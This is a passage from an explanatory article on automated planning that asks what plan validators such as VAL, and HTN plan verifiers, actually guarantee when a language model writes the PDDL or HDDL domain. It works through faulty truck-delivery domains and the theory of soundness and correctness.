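# What plan verification guarantees when a language model writes the planning domain

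## Planning domains, hierarchies and plan checkers

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into a desired one. It is used in space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017, *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*). The program that searches for the sequence, called the planner, is usually general-purpose. The same planner can route trucks or schedule measurements because all its information about either task comes from a separate file, the domain model, which describes the available actions. A second file describes the particular problem.

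If the domain model is right, a plan that passes the planner's rules will work. Specialists used to write domain models by hand, but researchers increasingly ask large language models to write them from an ordinary English description and leave the search for a plan to the planner. Whether the domain model is right therefore deserves more scrutiny than it used to get.

### States, operators and plans

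In a small delivery problem, truck t and package p1 start at place A, package p2 starts at place B, and both packages must reach place C. Roads join every pair of places.

A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. The initial state here is

s₀ = {at(t, A), at(p1, A), at(p2, B)}.

Any fact missing from the set counts as false. Planning researchers call this convention the closed-world assumption, and *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) adopts it. The goal, {at(p1, C), at(p2, C)}, is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and it doesn't specify where the truck finishes.

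An operator, or action schema, describes one kind of action. It has parameters, which stand for objects, and preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can perform the action. Its add effects are the facts that become true afterwards, and its delete effects are the facts that stop being true. Three operators are enough for the truck:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete effects | Add effects |
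|---|---|---|---|
| load(p, t, l) | at(p, l), at(t, l) | at(p, l) | in(p, t) |
| drive(t, x, y) | at(t, x) | at(t, x) | at(t, y) |
| unload(p, t, l) | in(p, t), at(t, l) | in(p, t) | at(p, l) |

Putting particular objects in place of the parameters gives an action, such as load(p1, t, A). An action is applicable in a state s if s contains all its preconditions. The new state is then

s′ = (s \ del) ∪ add,

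that is, the old state minus the delete effects, plus the add effects. Loading p1 at A removes at(p1, A), adds in(p1, t), and produces {at(t, A), in(p1, t), at(p2, B)}. The truck and p2 stay where they were, because the operator does not mention them. This makes the notation compact, but it also means that an omission is never neutral. Leave at(p, l) out of the delete effects of load, and the package is in the truck and still on the ground at A.

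A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state that its predecessors produce, and the last state contains the goal. One plan for the truck is

load(p1, t, A), drive(t, A, B), load(p2, t, B), drive(t, B, C), unload(p1, t, C), unload(p2, t, C).

This is classical planning, the simplest kind, which assumes that nothing changes except through the plan's actions, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that the planner has complete information about the initial state. Other kinds of planning relax these assumptions to handle durations, chance or missing information.

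Most planners read their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL. Its original manual, *PDDL*, written for a planning competition in 1998, describes the language's purpose as expressing the "physics" of a domain, as opposed to advice on how to search for a plan. In PDDL the load operator looks like this, with question marks in front of the parameters and "not" in front of a delete effect:

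```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?l - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?t ?l))
  :effect (and (not (at ?p ?l)) (in ?p ?t)))
```

The domain file holds the types, the predicates (at, in) and the operators. The problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal, so one domain file can serve any number of delivery problems.

A planner takes the two files and searches for a plan. A plan validator takes the same two files and a finished plan from any source, then accepts or rejects the plan. VAL, the best-known validator, does this by working through the actions in order. Neither program carries out the plan. In the usual arrangement, which Shrinah and Eder (2018) describe in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, a separate component called the executive does that, and the domain model is tested against the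 real world only at that stage.

### Tasks and methods

People usually think of a delivery job as a series of steps, such as fetching the package, taking it to C and dropping it off, rather than as a set of facts to bring about. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning builds on this idea and goes back to a 1975 planner called NOAH. An HTN problem starts from a list of tasks, called a task network. Each task is either an ordinary action or a compound task, which is a named activity that can't be executed directly. A method is a rule for replacing a compound task with subtasks, sometimes only under stated conditions.

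The replacement step is called decomposition. The planner takes the compound task out of the network and puts the method's subtasks in its place. The subtasks inherit the task's position: whatever had to happen before the task must now happen before all of them, and likewise for whatever had to happen after it. The planner continues until only actions remain, and those actions must be executable from the initial state.

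The standard language here is HDDL, which Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2020) proposed in *HDDL* as an extension of PDDL. For the truck, one compound task is enough: deliver(p, d), with C as the destination d in both jobs. A correct method for it is

```
(:method m-deliver
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x ?l ?d - location)
  :task (deliver ?p ?d)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (drive ?t ?x ?l)
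    (load ?p ?t ?l)
    (drive ?t ?l ?d)
    (unload ?p ?t ?d)))
```

The truck drives from its location (?x) to the package's location (?l), loads the package, drives to the destination and unloads. The method needs no conditions of its own because the preconditions of drive and load already force ?x and ?l to be these locations. In p1 the truck starts at A, so the first step becomes drive(t, A, A), which deletes at(t, A) and adds it back, leaving the state unchanged. Höller and colleagues avoid such idle steps in their transport example by making "get to a place" another compound task, with an empty method for a truck that is already there.

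With this method, delivering both packages always takes eight actions, four for each. The six-action plan above, which collects p2 on the way, achieves the same goal but does not follow from the method, so it is not a solution to the hierarchical problem. A reader can't tell from the file whether the method's author meant to exclude the shorter plan (perhaps because each customer pays for a separate trip) or didn't think of it.

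Höller and colleagues define a compound task in HDDL as only a name with parameters. Unlike an action, a compound task such as deliver(p, C) has no preconditions or effects, so the file doesn't specify that the package should be at C when the task ends. A human reader infers this from the word "deliver". HDDL also makes the goal optional, so an author who lists only tasks specifies no desired end state.

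### Who writes the domain model

Writing these files by hand is slow, and few people can do it. *Knowledge Engineering Tools in Planning*, by Shah, Chrpa and colleagues, compares three ways of encoding real applications, including the management of road accidents. In the traditional method, a PDDL expert using a text editor produced a first version quickly, but that version then needed a great deal of testing and repair. The expert could debug it only by running planners on toy problems, checking the resulting plans for signs of trouble, changing the model and repeating this until no more bugs turned up. Forgotten constraints often caused these bugs. The finished models usually had no documentation, which made them hard for anyone else to maintain.

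Better tools exist, such as GIPO, which Shah and colleagues tried. It checks the parts of a domain model against each other and rules out several classes of error in advance. But at a 2016 competition in knowledge engineering for planning, most teams used only a text editor, and McCluskey and colleagues report that some did not know the tools existed.

Hierarchical domains take even more work to write, because someone has to supply tasks and methods as well as operators. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, point out that they are also harder to validate, debug and maintain. Even experts make mistakes when writing them. In 2000 the International Planning Competition disqualified the HTN planner SHOP. According to Georgievski and Aiello, the stated reason was badly written domain knowledge, which led SHOP to produce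 plans that did not solve the competition's problems.

There is a smaller case in the paper that introduced HDDL. Its printed method for deliver sends the truck to the package's location, ?lp, and then has it pick the package up at ?ld, the destination. The diagram of the same method has the right variable. Since ?lp and ?ld are both locations, a parser would accept the listing. (Another method in the paper uses a variable that its parameter list leaves out, and that is a slip a parser can catch.)

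Language models could remove much of this labour. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed about 80 papers and reports on using them to build planning models. They argued that language models were unreliable planners, prone to lose track of what actions require and change, but good at turning prose into structured text, including PDDL, which was probably in their training data. That argument weakens as language models get better at planning. Tantakoun and colleagues also argued that a symbolic planner guarantees the soundness of its plans and a language model does not, which remains true however good the language model's plans are.

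The division of labour is also attractive because it separates interpreting the language from solving the planning problem "once a correct formal model is available", as *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) puts it. The difficulty is getting a correct model. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) describes the domains that language models write as "often syntactically correct but semantically flawed". The HDDL listing has the same kind of flaw, but a language model can write domain models far faster than anyone can read them.

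### What "correct" can refer to

Someone who calls a plan correct may mean that the plan fits the domain model, that the domain model fits the written description, or that the description fits the world.

A validator is a program that checks a plan against a domain model. Both are formal objects, and the update rule defines what each action does, so the validator can compute a yes-or-no answer.

Comparing a domain model with a description is harder. McCluskey and colleagues treat the domain model as a formal specification of part of an application's requirements, and call it accurate if everything it asserts is true when its symbols are interpreted as the things the requirements describe. To check an operator, they propose filling in its parameters in every reachable way, translating the preconditions and effects back into the application's terms, and asking whether the action could happen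 under those preconditions and would have those effects. For unload, that means asking whether a package in a truck at C can be unloaded at C, and whether it is then at C and no longer in the truck. A person can answer both questions quickly. But the check is informal when the requirements are informal, as McCluskey and colleagues concede, and requirements written as an English paragraph are very informal.

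Programs can do part of this work by looking for inconsistencies, which make a model wrong under any reading. If load required the package both to be at the truck's location and not to be there, the action could never be applied, and a program can detect this without any description of trucks. But a consistent model can still be wrong. If unload lacked the precondition at(t, l), the model would still be consistent. Yet for a problem whose only goal is at(p1, C), a validator would accept the two-step plan load(p1, t, A), unload(p1, t, C), in which the package reaches C while the truck stays at A.

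Experimenters often get around the informality by treating a hand-written domain model, called a reference model, as the truth. They can then compare two formal models, for instance by counting the predicates that the new one lacks. This makes measurement possible in experiments, but it is not much help to someone who wants a new domain model because none exists yet.

The description can also fail to match the world. Suppose the truck has room for only one package and the description does not mention it. Even if a language model translated every sentence faithfully and a validator accepted the six-action plan, the driver would be at B with no room in the truck for p2. The eight-action plan would still work, because it finishes one delivery before starting the other. A plan can succeed even when the domain model is wrong, so a successful delivery or two is weak evidence that the domain model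 is right.

A mistake introduced at any point can make the domain model over-permissive, over-restrictive or both. An over-permissive model accepts plans that fail in the intended environment, as the faulty unload does. An over-restrictive model rejects plans that would have worked, as the HDDL listing does by requiring a package to be collected from its destination. A faithful model avoids both errors because its actions and tasks behave as the environment does. Over-restriction is easier to notice when the planner finds no plan at all, since this alerts the user to a problem. An over-permissive model yields a plan that passes validation and then fails in execution or, as Shrinah and Eder warn, executes and does harm.

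Symbolic verification checks whether a plan is valid in its domain model. If a language model wrote the domain model, how confident can we be that the domain model matches the description it was written from, and that the description matches the world?

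## What a plan validator proves about a sequence of actions

The plan validator VAL began as a tool for checking the several thousand plans that entrants' planners produced for the Third International Planning Competition (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004).

### The check, step by step

For a classical plan, the check goes like this:

1. Parse the domain file, the problem file and the plan. Each action in the plan must name an operator and supply objects of the right types.
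2. Starting from the written initial state, test the next action's preconditions in the current state. If any of them fails, reject the plan.
3. Otherwise update the state with the action's effects, and go back to step 2 for the next action.
4. When no actions are left, test the goal in the final state, and accept the plan if the goal holds.

Howey and colleagues call a plan executable if it passes all the precondition tests, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. An executable plan produces exactly one sequence of states, so one pass through the actions is enough. (This ease does not extend to every planning language. *Expressive Power of PDDL+* proves that no algorithm can decide the validity of every plan in PDDL+, an extension with events that happen outside the plan.)

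VAL can also advise on repairs. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose start action has many preconditions and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL identifies the unmet precondition, and a human planner revises the plan and tries again. They used this cycle in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander. VAL only advises on changes to the plan, not to the domain model. If the domain model included a precondition that the real machine lacks, VAL would advise an engineer to repair a plan that already worked.

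When VAL accepts a plan π for a domain model D, an initial state s₀ and a goal g, it has established a conditional:

*If the world starts in s₀, and if every action needs and changes exactly what D lists for it, then carrying out π achieves g.*

The validator proves this conditional statement as a whole, but it does not prove either of the conditions. VAL's developers Long and Fox, in *Validating plans with exogenous events* (2004), describe the question as whether a plan is "valid with respect to the domain model".

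### Validators with proofs of their own

*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes validators as certificate checkers, fairly small, independent programs that check a planner's output. Using a validator removes the need to trust the planner, but users still have to trust the validator, which can have bugs like any other program.

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL sometimes accepted incorrect plans. If an action had the precondition P(OA, OB), VAL treated the fact P(O, AOB) as satisfying it, although that fact concerns different objects. This presumably happened because both pairs of names become OAOB when joined. VAL also rejected some valid plans that contained an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 competition problems.

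Abdulaziz and Lammich therefore wrote a definition of plan validity in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The definition takes about 50 lines, compared with 224 for the corresponding part of VAL, so a person can reasonably read it. They then proved that their own validator reports success if and only if the problem is well-formed and the plan is valid under this definition. The validator is about as fast as VAL.

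Users must still trust the parser, the command-line interface, Isabelle itself, and the judgement that those 50 lines capture what PDDL means. Still, the theorem removes a source of wrong verdicts that years of use in competitions had not exposed. It gives no assurance about the domain model, because it holds for every well-formed domain, including one that allows a truck to be in three places at once.

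### One missing effect

Suppose a language model writes the truck domain correctly except that drive(t, x, y) lacks its delete effect, at(t, x). Driving now adds the new location and leaves the old one in place. Someone submits this plan:

drive(t, A, B), load(p2, t, B), load(p1, t, A), drive(t, B, C), unload(p2, t, C), unload(p1, t, C).

| Action | Truck's location in the faulty model | Truck's location in the intended environment |
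|---|---|---|
| (start) | A | A |
| drive(t, A, B) | A and B | B |
| load(p2, t, B) | A and B | B |
| load(p1, t, A) | A and B | B, so the action fails |
| drive(t, B, C) | A, B and C | |
| unload(p2, t, C) | A, B and C | |
| unload(p1, t, C) | A, B and C | |

Every precondition holds in the faulty model, and both packages are at C in the final state, so the validator accepts the plan. In the intended environment, the third step is impossible because p1 is at A and the truck has left. Anyone who looked at the computed states would notice the truck's growing list of locations, but the validator does not report an error because nothing in the file rules out a truck being in two places.

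The faulty domain also accepts the correct plan, which loads p1 before leaving A, but a planner won't necessarily find that one. Any plan for this problem needs at least six actions: two loads, two unloads, a drive to B and a drive to C. The faulty domain accepts 70 different plans of that length, largely because the truck is still at A after it drives away and can load p1 at any time. Only two of the 70 work, and they differ only in which package is unloaded first.

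### When validity carries over

Some errors in the domain model never cause the validator to accept a plan that will fail. To identify them, we assume that the intended environment can also be described by preconditions, add effects and delete effects, that the goal in the file is the one the user wants, and that no precondition or goal contains a negation.

Let s₀, s₁, … be the states that the validator computes and r₀, r₁, … the real ones. For an action a, let pre(a), add(a) and del(a) be the sets in the file, and let preʳ(a), addʳ(a) and delʳ(a) be what the action really needs, adds and removes. Validity carries over to the environment if the written initial state holds only true facts,

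s₀ ⊆ r₀,

and if, for every action a in the plan,

- preʳ(a) ⊆ pre(a): the written preconditions include all the real ones;
- add(a) ⊆ addʳ(a): the written add effects all really happen;
- delʳ(a) ⊆ del(a): the written delete effects include all the real ones.

The proof is an induction showing that sᵢ ⊆ rᵢ at every step, or in other words that every fact in the validator's state is true. This holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds after i actions, and let a be the next one. The validator accepted a, so pre(a) ⊆ sᵢ. Then preʳ(a) ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ sᵢ ⊆ rᵢ, and a is really possible. Now take any fact f in the validator's next state, (sᵢ \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). If f is in add(a), it is also in addʳ(a), so it really becomes true. If not, f was in sᵢ and is not in del(a). In that case f was true before, and because del(a) includes every real deletion, a does not remove it. Either way f is in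 rᵢ₊₁. After the last action, the goal is a subset of the validator's final state, hence of the real one, and the plan has worked. ∎

The faulty drive breaks the chain at once. After the first action, the validator's state contains at(t, A) and the real state does not.

Vladimir Lifschitz published an earlier form of this result in 1987, as a soundness theorem for STRIPS, the formalism behind PDDL's basic operators. *AI Planning Languages Semantics* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2020) includes a computer-checked version. Its proof file, *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, defines an operator as sound if, whenever its preconditions hold, the action is possible, everything on its add list comes true, and every true fact that is not on its delete list stays true. If the initial description is true and all the operators are sound, any plan the validator accepts can be carried out and produces the result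 the validator computed.

The same file also contains a proof that the actions in every well-formed PDDL plan are sound, which requires the operators to match the real actions. The proof constructs these "real" actions from the preconditions and effects in the domain file, so they match by construction. Anyone planning for an actual truck has to establish in some other way that the operators match what the truck does.

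### Errors that accept too much and errors that reject too much

Each of the four inclusions can fail in one direction without affecting soundness. The table sorts the possible errors by whether they affect soundness, still for domains without "not".

| Part of the model | Over-permissive error: accepted plans can fail | Over-restrictive error: working plans can be rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A false fact, such as p2 being at A | A missing fact, such as the location of p2 |
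| Preconditions | A missing one: unload does not require the truck to be there | A superfluous one: load requires the truck to be at a depot |
| Add effects | A spurious one: drive also puts p1 in the truck | A missing one: unload does not put the package at l |
| Delete effects | A missing one: drive leaves the truck at x | A spurious one: load removes the truck from l |

Over-restrictive errors reduce completeness because they make the validator reject plans that would have worked. This can be serious. For example, if the unload action never puts a package anywhere, no plan can deliver one. A domain model whose actions all have impossible preconditions would satisfy the carry-over condition but be useless. However, over-restrictive errors cannot make an accepted plan fail, and some algorithms deliberately learn domain models whose only errors are of this kind.

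If all four inclusions are reversed, the same proof shows that when a model has only over-permissive errors, the validator accepts every plan that really works. One way Oswald and colleagues improve generated domains is to run plans that work in the reference model through VAL. When VAL rejects one, they pass the inapplicable action or unmet goal back to the language model as a clue to a bad precondition or a missing effect. This test can reveal over-restriction but not the faulty drive, because every good plan still passes.

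A single mistake can make the domain model both accept bad plans and reject good ones. For example, if a precondition uses the wrong variable, the file lacks a condition that the action needs and contains one that it doesn't need.

The table lists a missing add effect as harming only completeness, but when a domain has negative preconditions, the omission can also make the validator accept a plan that fails in reality. Suppose the truck has room for one package. The real load action requires that the truck is not full, and it makes full(t) true. The file has the precondition "not full(t)" but omits full(t) from load's add effects. Because full(t) never enters the validator's states, the precondition always holds, and the validator accepts a plan that loads p1 at A and then p2 at B. The real truck has no room for p2 at B.

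The induction guarantees only that every fact in the validator's state is true. Under the closed-world assumption, the validator also treats every missing fact as false, which the four inclusions do not justify. For facts that appear both with and without "not", the file must be exactly right about what becomes true and what becomes false. Abdulaziz and Lammich had to strengthen Lifschitz's definition for this reason. They also require that a false fact stay false unless it is on the add list, and that a fact an operator deletes without adding it back really become false.

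An author can avoid "not" by using a positive fact instead, such as empty(t), which load requires and deletes. The original theorem then applies again, but the original danger also returns. An author who forgets that load fills the truck will now fail to delete empty(t), which is an over-permissive error.

### Preconditions without end

The carry-over condition requires the file to include all the real preconditions. For an actual truck, nobody can write them all down, because there is always another to add. Driving to B takes fuel, a driver, a road without a fallen tree across it and a bridge that is still standing. McCarthy's *Circumscription*, a founding paper on reasoning with incomplete information, opens with this difficulty, which it calls the qualification problem. It illustrates the problem with a puzzle about crossing a river by boat. A stubborn listener objects that the boat might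 leak or have no oars and, when those objections are answered, suggests a sea monster. Effects raise a similar difficulty, called the ramification problem. An action can have more consequences than anyone would sensibly record, and an unrecorded one may be a missing delete effect.

McCarthy's remedy was a formal way for a reasoner to assume, without proof, that the obstacles it can identify are the only ones. A validator in effect relies on the same assumption whenever it treats an operator's listed preconditions as complete.

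The "intended environment" therefore has to be an idealised one, with open roads and a working engine, and a plan's validity carries over to the real world only while those assumptions hold. Whoever writes the operators can reasonably leave out fallen trees, but not unload's requirement that the truck be at the place of unloading, since a plan that ignores it fails every time. They have to decide which conditions are too remote to include, and an English paragraph about a delivery company seldom settles this.

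### Consistency and correctness

Computer scientists argued about what a correctness proof guarantees for programs before anyone raised the question for machine-written planning domains. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were on their way. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof of the system's correctness would not have helped, because the program did not fail in terms of its model, which had left out the moon.

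Smith argues that a so-called proof of correctness shows that two formal descriptions, the program and its specification, are compatible. He wanted to call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". One of his examples is a program that must split a number C into factors A and B with A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. This meets the specification and the proof is sound, but nobody wanted that answer. Smith also gives an example for each column of the table. A buyer who orders a refrigerator by listing its properties may get a "deliciously cool plastic bag" that has them all, while a strict temperature requirement would rule out a good refrigerator once someone runs a toaster inside it.

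Smith's remarks on simulation apply to VAL almost word for word. A simulation runs on the model, so it cannot test whether the model fits the world. His objection also applies to the carry-over theorem. The theorem compares the domain file with a second formal description, in which someone has already written the real preconditions and effects as sets.

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson blamed unsafe requirements for virtually all accidents involving software, in a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes. If planning is similar, most of the danger is in what a validator does not check.

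The best reply accepts that the guarantee is conditional but defends its value. The philosopher James Fetzer had argued that nobody could prove anything with certainty about a program running on a physical machine. In 1989, Barwise answered in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that all applied mathematics is in the same position. A theorem about a model is informative about the world to the extent that the model fits, and evidence for the fit has to come from outside the proof. Barwise called forgetting this the Fallacy of Identification. He also reported the view of two computer scientists, John Dobson and Brian Randell, that a correctness proof rules out only certain kinds of errors. Smith would not have disputed this. He thought such proofs very useful, partly because trying to construct one often reveals errors in the model.

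Barwise's argument is a good defence of program verification, but it supports plan validation less. He was confident about models of computers because people build computers and understand them well. He was much less confident about models of the environment a computer operates in, and blamed many supposed program bugs on situations the designers had not anticipated. A planning domain is almost entirely a model of an environment, so his argument gives more reason to trust the Isabelle proof about the validator than to trust an accepted plan for the truck.

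Acceptance does rule out plans that fail by the file's own rules, such as one that unloads a package it never loaded or stops before the goal. Such mistakes are easy to make in a plan of two hundred steps, whether a person or a machine writes it. Acceptance also makes later failures easier to trace. If someone carries out the accepted truck plan, it stops at load(p1, t, A) because the truck isn't at A. The initial state was right about the truck's location, so one of the two earlier actions, either the load at B or drive, must have changed it without the file recording the change.

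## What verification adds when plans come from task hierarchies

The faulty truck plan failed visibly because the driver could not load a package that was somewhere else. In a hierarchical domain, an accepted plan can run without any action failing and still leave the package in the truck.

### The conditions on a solution

An HTN problem supplies an initial state s₀ and some initial tasks T₀, such as deliver(p1, C) followed by deliver(p2, C). A sequence of actions π is a solution if it meets two conditions:

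- *Derivability*, written T₀ →* π: applying methods to the initial tasks, any number of times, can produce exactly the actions in π, in an order that the methods and the initial tasks permit.
- *Executability*: π is executable from s₀, in the same sense as a classical plan.

*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) uses only these conditions in its definition. Other definitions, such as the one in *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026), add a goal for the final state but allow it to be empty. Definitions also differ on plans whose actions are only partly ordered. The standard definition accepts such a plan if at least one order works. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues) requires every order to work, because finding one that does can be hard in itself. This difference disappears when the plan is a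 finished sequence of actions.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2017) point out in *This Is a Solution! (. . . but Is It though?)* that VAL can already check executability, so their program, the first verifier for HTN plans, checks only derivability. The derivability check rejects the six-action truck plan, which VAL accepts.

When a verifier accepts an HTN plan for a domain model D, it has established this:

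*If the world starts in s₀, and if every action needs and changes exactly what D lists for it, then someone can carry out all of π, and π is one of the ways of performing T₀ that the methods in D permit.*

The corresponding statement for a classical plan ended with "achieves g". Here there may be no g to achieve.

### How verifiers look for a derivation

Checking executability still takes one pass through the plan. Checking derivability is harder because the plan lists only actions, so the verifier has to work out which methods could have produced them.

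This is easiest in a totally ordered domain, where the initial tasks and the subtasks of every method come in a fixed sequence. Such a domain has the same structure as a context-free grammar, the kind that linguists and compiler writers use. Actions correspond to words, compound tasks to categories such as "noun phrase", and methods to the rules for rewriting a category, so verifying a plan amounts to parsing a sentence. Lin, Behnke and colleagues, in *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, adapt a standard parsing algorithm called CYK. In outline, it works like this:

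1. Split long methods into rules with at most two subtasks. The method for deliver becomes "drive, then R1", where R1 is "load, then R2" and R2 is "drive, then unload".
2. For each single action in the plan, record the tasks that could have produced it.
3. For longer and longer stretches of the plan, record every task whose two subtasks match two adjacent shorter stretches.
4. Accept the plan if the initial task is on record for the whole of it. (If there are several initial tasks, a new top-level task can stand for the sequence.)

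In the eight-action plan, the algorithm recognises the first four actions as deliver(p1, C) and the last four as deliver(p2, C). In the six-action plan with its two unloads swapped, it recognises the middle four actions as deliver(p2, C). It rejects this plan because no method accounts for the load of p1 before those four actions or the unload of p1 after them.

The running time is polynomial, so long plans are manageable in practice. The number of methods can increase the running time more than the length of the plan does. Lin and colleagues mention problems with more than 10,000 methods, while plans usually have fewer than a thousand actions.

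Parsing gets much harder if the two deliveries may happen in any order or overlap. The following plan is then a solution:

drive(t, A, A), load(p1, t, A), drive(t, A, C), drive(t, C, B), load(p2, t, B), drive(t, B, C), unload(p1, t, C), unload(p2, t, C).

The truck passes through C with p1 on board, fetches p2 and unloads both packages at the end. Actions 1, 2, 3 and 7 make up the first delivery, and the others make up the second. Since the actions of a task are no longer consecutive, the verifier has to determine which action belongs to which task.

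Behnke and colleagues proved that this general problem is NP-complete, so a proposed derivation is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. The result holds even if no action has preconditions or effects, so the difficulty comes entirely from the hierarchy and the ordering. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem stays NP-complete even without compound tasks, when there are only several independent chains of actions of two kinds, a and b. The verifier must decide whether the plan interleaves the chains. For example, the chains ab and ba can produce abba but not aabb. No known method is fast for arbitrarily many chains. If the actions instead form a single chain or have no order at all, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

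In practice, verifiers for partially ordered plans use programs designed for search to look for a derivation. The 2017 verifier translates the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Its formula describes a tree with the initial tasks in the top layer and the plan in the bottom one. Variables record which task occupies each position and which method replaces it, and the formula requires the subtasks to match the method and inherit the task's place in the order. An assignment that makes the formula true is a derivation. The formula also needs a limit on the tree's height. Behnke and colleagues had to lower their earlier limit by a factor of up to 1,000 to keep the formula small enough to build. The verifier then handled most test cases in under 100 seconds, though the slowest took 1,123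 seconds.

Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues (2022), in *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*, translate plan verification into a planning problem and give it to an ordinary HTN planner. Their method outperformed the SAT and parsing verifiers of the time. In *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, Lin, Behnke and Bercher describe a newer SAT verifier that has since overtaken this method on partially ordered problems.

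The verifier also doesn't have to search for a decomposition if the planner supplies one. Höller, Behnke and colleagues proposed in *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) that competitors submit the decompositions they used along with each plan. The verifier then only has to check that each decomposition step applies a method from the domain file.

### Tasks that are only names

All these programs search for a derivation that uses the methods in the file. None of them can check whether the methods accomplish what the task's name suggests, because compound tasks in standard HTN planning are "just names", as Bercher and colleagues put it.

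One way to see this is to replace "deliver" with "task17" throughout the domain and problem files. Every plan that was a solution before is still a solution, and every plan that wasn't still isn't. As far as the formalism is concerned, deliver(p, C) is whatever its methods produce. A method therefore cannot be wrong about what delivering involves, because nothing else in the file defines it. (Some formalisms let authors give a compound task preconditions and effects of its own, which a checker can compare with the methods.)

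Suppose a language model writes all three truck operators correctly but leaves the last subtask out of the method:

```
(:method m-deliver
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?x ?l ?d - location)
  :task (deliver ?p ?d)
  :ordered-subtasks (and
    (drive ?t ?x ?l)
    (load ?p ?t ?l)
    (drive ?t ?l ?d)))
```

A planner can now solve the problem with

drive(t, A, A), load(p1, t, A), drive(t, A, C), drive(t, C, B), load(p2, t, B), drive(t, B, C).

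The verifier accepts the plan because it is executable and can be derived by applying the method twice. A real driver could also carry out every step. But the final state is {at(t, C), in(p1, t), in(p2, t)}, so both packages are still in the truck and neither customer has received one.

An empty method can do even more damage. HDDL has an empty method for a truck that is already in place. By analogy, a language model might add a method for deliver with no subtasks, meant for a package already at its destination, but omit that condition. Both initial tasks can then be decomposed into nothing, leaving a plan with no actions, which is trivially executable. The verification algorithm of Behnke and colleagues tests an empty plan only by checking whether the initial task can be decomposed this way. Including the correct four-step method in the same file doesn't prevent this, and a planner that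 favors short plans will return the empty one.

A separate goal, {at(p1, C), at(p2, C)}, changes both outcomes:

| Fault in the methods | Possible result without a goal | Result with the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The only method for deliver omits unload | An accepted plan that leaves both packages in the truck | No plan |
| An unconditional empty method sits beside the correct one | An accepted plan with no actions | A plan that delivers both packages |

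The goal exposes the first fault, which would otherwise go unnoticed. HTN planners normally can't add an action that no method calls for, so they can't add the missing unloads and the search fails. Behnke and colleagues also describe a variant that allows such additions, HTN planning with task insertion. With that variant, the planner could add the unloads itself.

The competition was able to disqualify SHOP because it judged plans by an outside standard of this kind. But a goal describes only the final state. Suppose the truck has to take a contract from A to C for a signature and then bring it back. The tasks are deliver(contract, C) followed by deliver(contract, A), and the natural goal is at(contract, A), which is true before the truck moves. With the empty method in the file, the plan with no actions passes again. The goal may also contain the same mistake as the domain if the same language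 model writes both after misreading the description.

### What a wrong method can and cannot do

For a domain with operators O and methods M, and no goal or method preconditions, the set of solutions is

Sol = Exec(O, s₀) ∩ Deriv(M, T₀),

where Exec contains the executable sequences and Deriv the derivable ones. Editing a method changes only Deriv. Every solution still belongs to Exec, so if the operators and the initial state are faithful, each accepted plan can really be carried out, however bad the methods are.

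Bad methods can allow plans that miss the task's purpose or rule out plans that would have served it. The method without unload does both, since its plans leave the packages in the truck and the plans that deliver them can no longer be derived. Lin and colleagues suggest testing domains, including hierarchical ones, on plans known to be good. This would catch the missing unload but not the empty method, because every good plan can still be derived with the empty method in the domain.

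Wrong operators also remove the guarantee that a plan can be executed. Suppose the method for deliver is correct, but the drive operator doesn't remove the truck from the place it leaves. After the first delivery, the model has the truck at both A and C. The verifier can therefore accept drive(t, A, B) as the start of the second delivery, although the real truck is at C. The plan fails at its fifth action because of the faulty operator, even though the method is correct.

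Errors in methods are milder in one respect, because they don't produce impossible actions such as loading a package at a place the truck has left. They may be harder to notice for the same reason. An impossible action stops the plan and points to a faulty operator, whereas the plan that omits the unloads runs to the end with no error.

This asymmetry depends on the operators containing all of the domain's physical constraints, but domain writers can put some of them in the hierarchy instead. Höller and colleagues observe that a transport domain can track every truck's location without any facts about where the trucks are. For example, it can use compound tasks such as trip-from-A and trip-from-B. One method for trip-from-A consists of the action go-A-B followed by trip-from-B, and other methods follow the same pattern, so the tasks still to be done encode the truck's position. The actions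 need no preconditions. Höller and colleagues say that the actions in such a domain make "no sense at all" without the hierarchy.

If a language model writes trip-from-A as go-A-B followed by trip-from-A, the truck can leave A and then perform an action that is possible only at A. This is the same error as in the faulty drive, but it is in a method, and VAL has no precondition that could expose it. The operators in such a domain are not faithful on their own, so the reassurance about executability does not apply.

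### When a method's precondition must hold

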